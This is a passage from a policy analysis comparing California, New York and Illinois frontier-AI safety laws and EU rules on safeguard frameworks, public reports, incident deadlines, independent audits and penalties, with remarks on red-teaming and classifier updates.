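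| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard testing | Developer describes its approach | Developer describes its approach "in detail" | Developer describes its approach |
| Framework review | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly, from 2028 |
| New public report | New or "substantially modified" model | New or "substantially modified" model | New or "substantially modified" model |
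| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

None of the laws prescribes a test that a safeguard has to pass. California's law (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025) requires a large developer to publish and comply with a framework that describes how it applies safeguards, reviews whether they are adequate, and uses third parties to assess them. The state can therefore penalise a company that promises a year-round bug bounty and closes it in March, but the law doesn't require a bounty if the company never promised one.

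A developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and of how far outside evaluators were involved. The laws do not define "substantially modified" but require the developer's framework to explain how the developer decides. New York's version of the statute, published by the New York State Senate, has almost the same wording. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a state office can adopt rules to implement the act, so New York might eventually issue a common definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that earlier drafts of the California law would have let the Attorney General revise some key definitions, but the final law provides instead for recommendations to the legislature.

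The American laws would require much less of the company in the invented example. It would publish a report in March and possibly another in June, depending on its own definition of a substantial modification. Retraining the classifier in April would probably not count as one, because the laws refer to changes in the model and the classifier is separate from it. The publication of the jailbreak in August would not by itself be a critical safety incident. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explains that legislators narrowed several categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. The company would still have to do whatever it promised in its own framework.

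### What the Illinois auditors check

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an independent auditor examines each year whether a large developer has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks and reports. The auditor gets all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and forbid copying. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

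Auditors have to assess the company's internal controls, but they don't have to attack its safeguards. If the company promises in its framework to run a red-team exercise before every major release, they can check that it took place, who did it and what the company did with the results. They could find the company compliant with its framework even if the testers had got past every safeguard. A yearly audit is therefore better suited to finding broken promises than weak classifiers. It could have revealed the gap in Anthropic's biology classifiers if the company had promised in its framework to use classifiers on every platform and the auditors had known about the contractor platforms.

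The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and payment cannot depend on the result. This may be less strict than the EU rule, because a consulting firm with no shares in a developer might still earn a great deal from joint work with it.

Lawyers disagree about when Illinois's public reports begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* gives January 2028, but the subsection requiring the reports has no separate start date, which suggests they begin in January 2027.

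### Objections from developers and safety advocates

The state laws differ little so far, which weakens the objection that companies will have to follow a different law in every state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are similar enough to form a de facto national standard. A company can generally satisfy all three by following the strictest version of each rule, such as the 72-hour deadline for incidents. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes an emerging patchwork of state rules and reports that the Trump administration strongly opposes state regulation of AI developers. Illinois would accept compliance with an equivalent federal law, provided it included independent audits.

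A shortage of qualified auditors may be hard to solve. Latham & Watkins points out that financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Illinois has given companies until 2028 to find suitable firms, which should help, but the people best qualified to judge red-teaming are also in demand to do it.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and called it a "trust-but-verify" approach, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The phrase fits Illinois's law better, since before passing SB 53, California dropped a proposal for yearly audits starting in 2030. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois law as a move from self-reporting to independent verification.

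Developers could also object that the EU's full assessments will delay useful updates, including some that make safeguards more accurate. The Code reduces these delays by letting developers reuse earlier work and by requiring an assessment only when a change undermines the case for accepting the risk. But any delay still gives a company a reason to decide that a change is not material.

The main safety problem is that companies set so many of their own standards. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee observed that SB 53 prescribed no particular standards for developers' safety plans. The governor had vetoed a stricter predecessor, and Fisher Phillips reports that analysts thought SB 53 was more likely to survive because it required disclosure instead of specific engineering measures. But fixed standards could become outdated, and a classifier could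 meet a required number of red-teaming hours while refusing too much traffic to be usable.

Penalties for breaking a framework may encourage companies to promise less. A developer that commits to 500 hours of red-teaming and does 400 has violated the law, while one that says it "may consider" red-teaming can do none without breaking its framework. New York's requirement to describe practices in detail could discourage such vague commitments if the state enforces it. The maximum first penalty of $1 million is also small for these companies. It is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large, and about what Brundage and colleagues estimate one second-level audit would cost.

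The European rules give officials more power, but using it takes expertise. When the Code was published, its chairs and vice-chairs called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and for a separate team to follow technical developments. They also wanted regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. They had written it for about five to 15 developers, but warned that hundreds of models could soon exceed the computing threshold at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Unless the Commission narrows the scope, its specialists will have to divide their time among many more companies. They would need time to examine the evidence, and perhaps to attack the classifier themselves, to challenge a developer's claim that retraining a classifier is not a material change.
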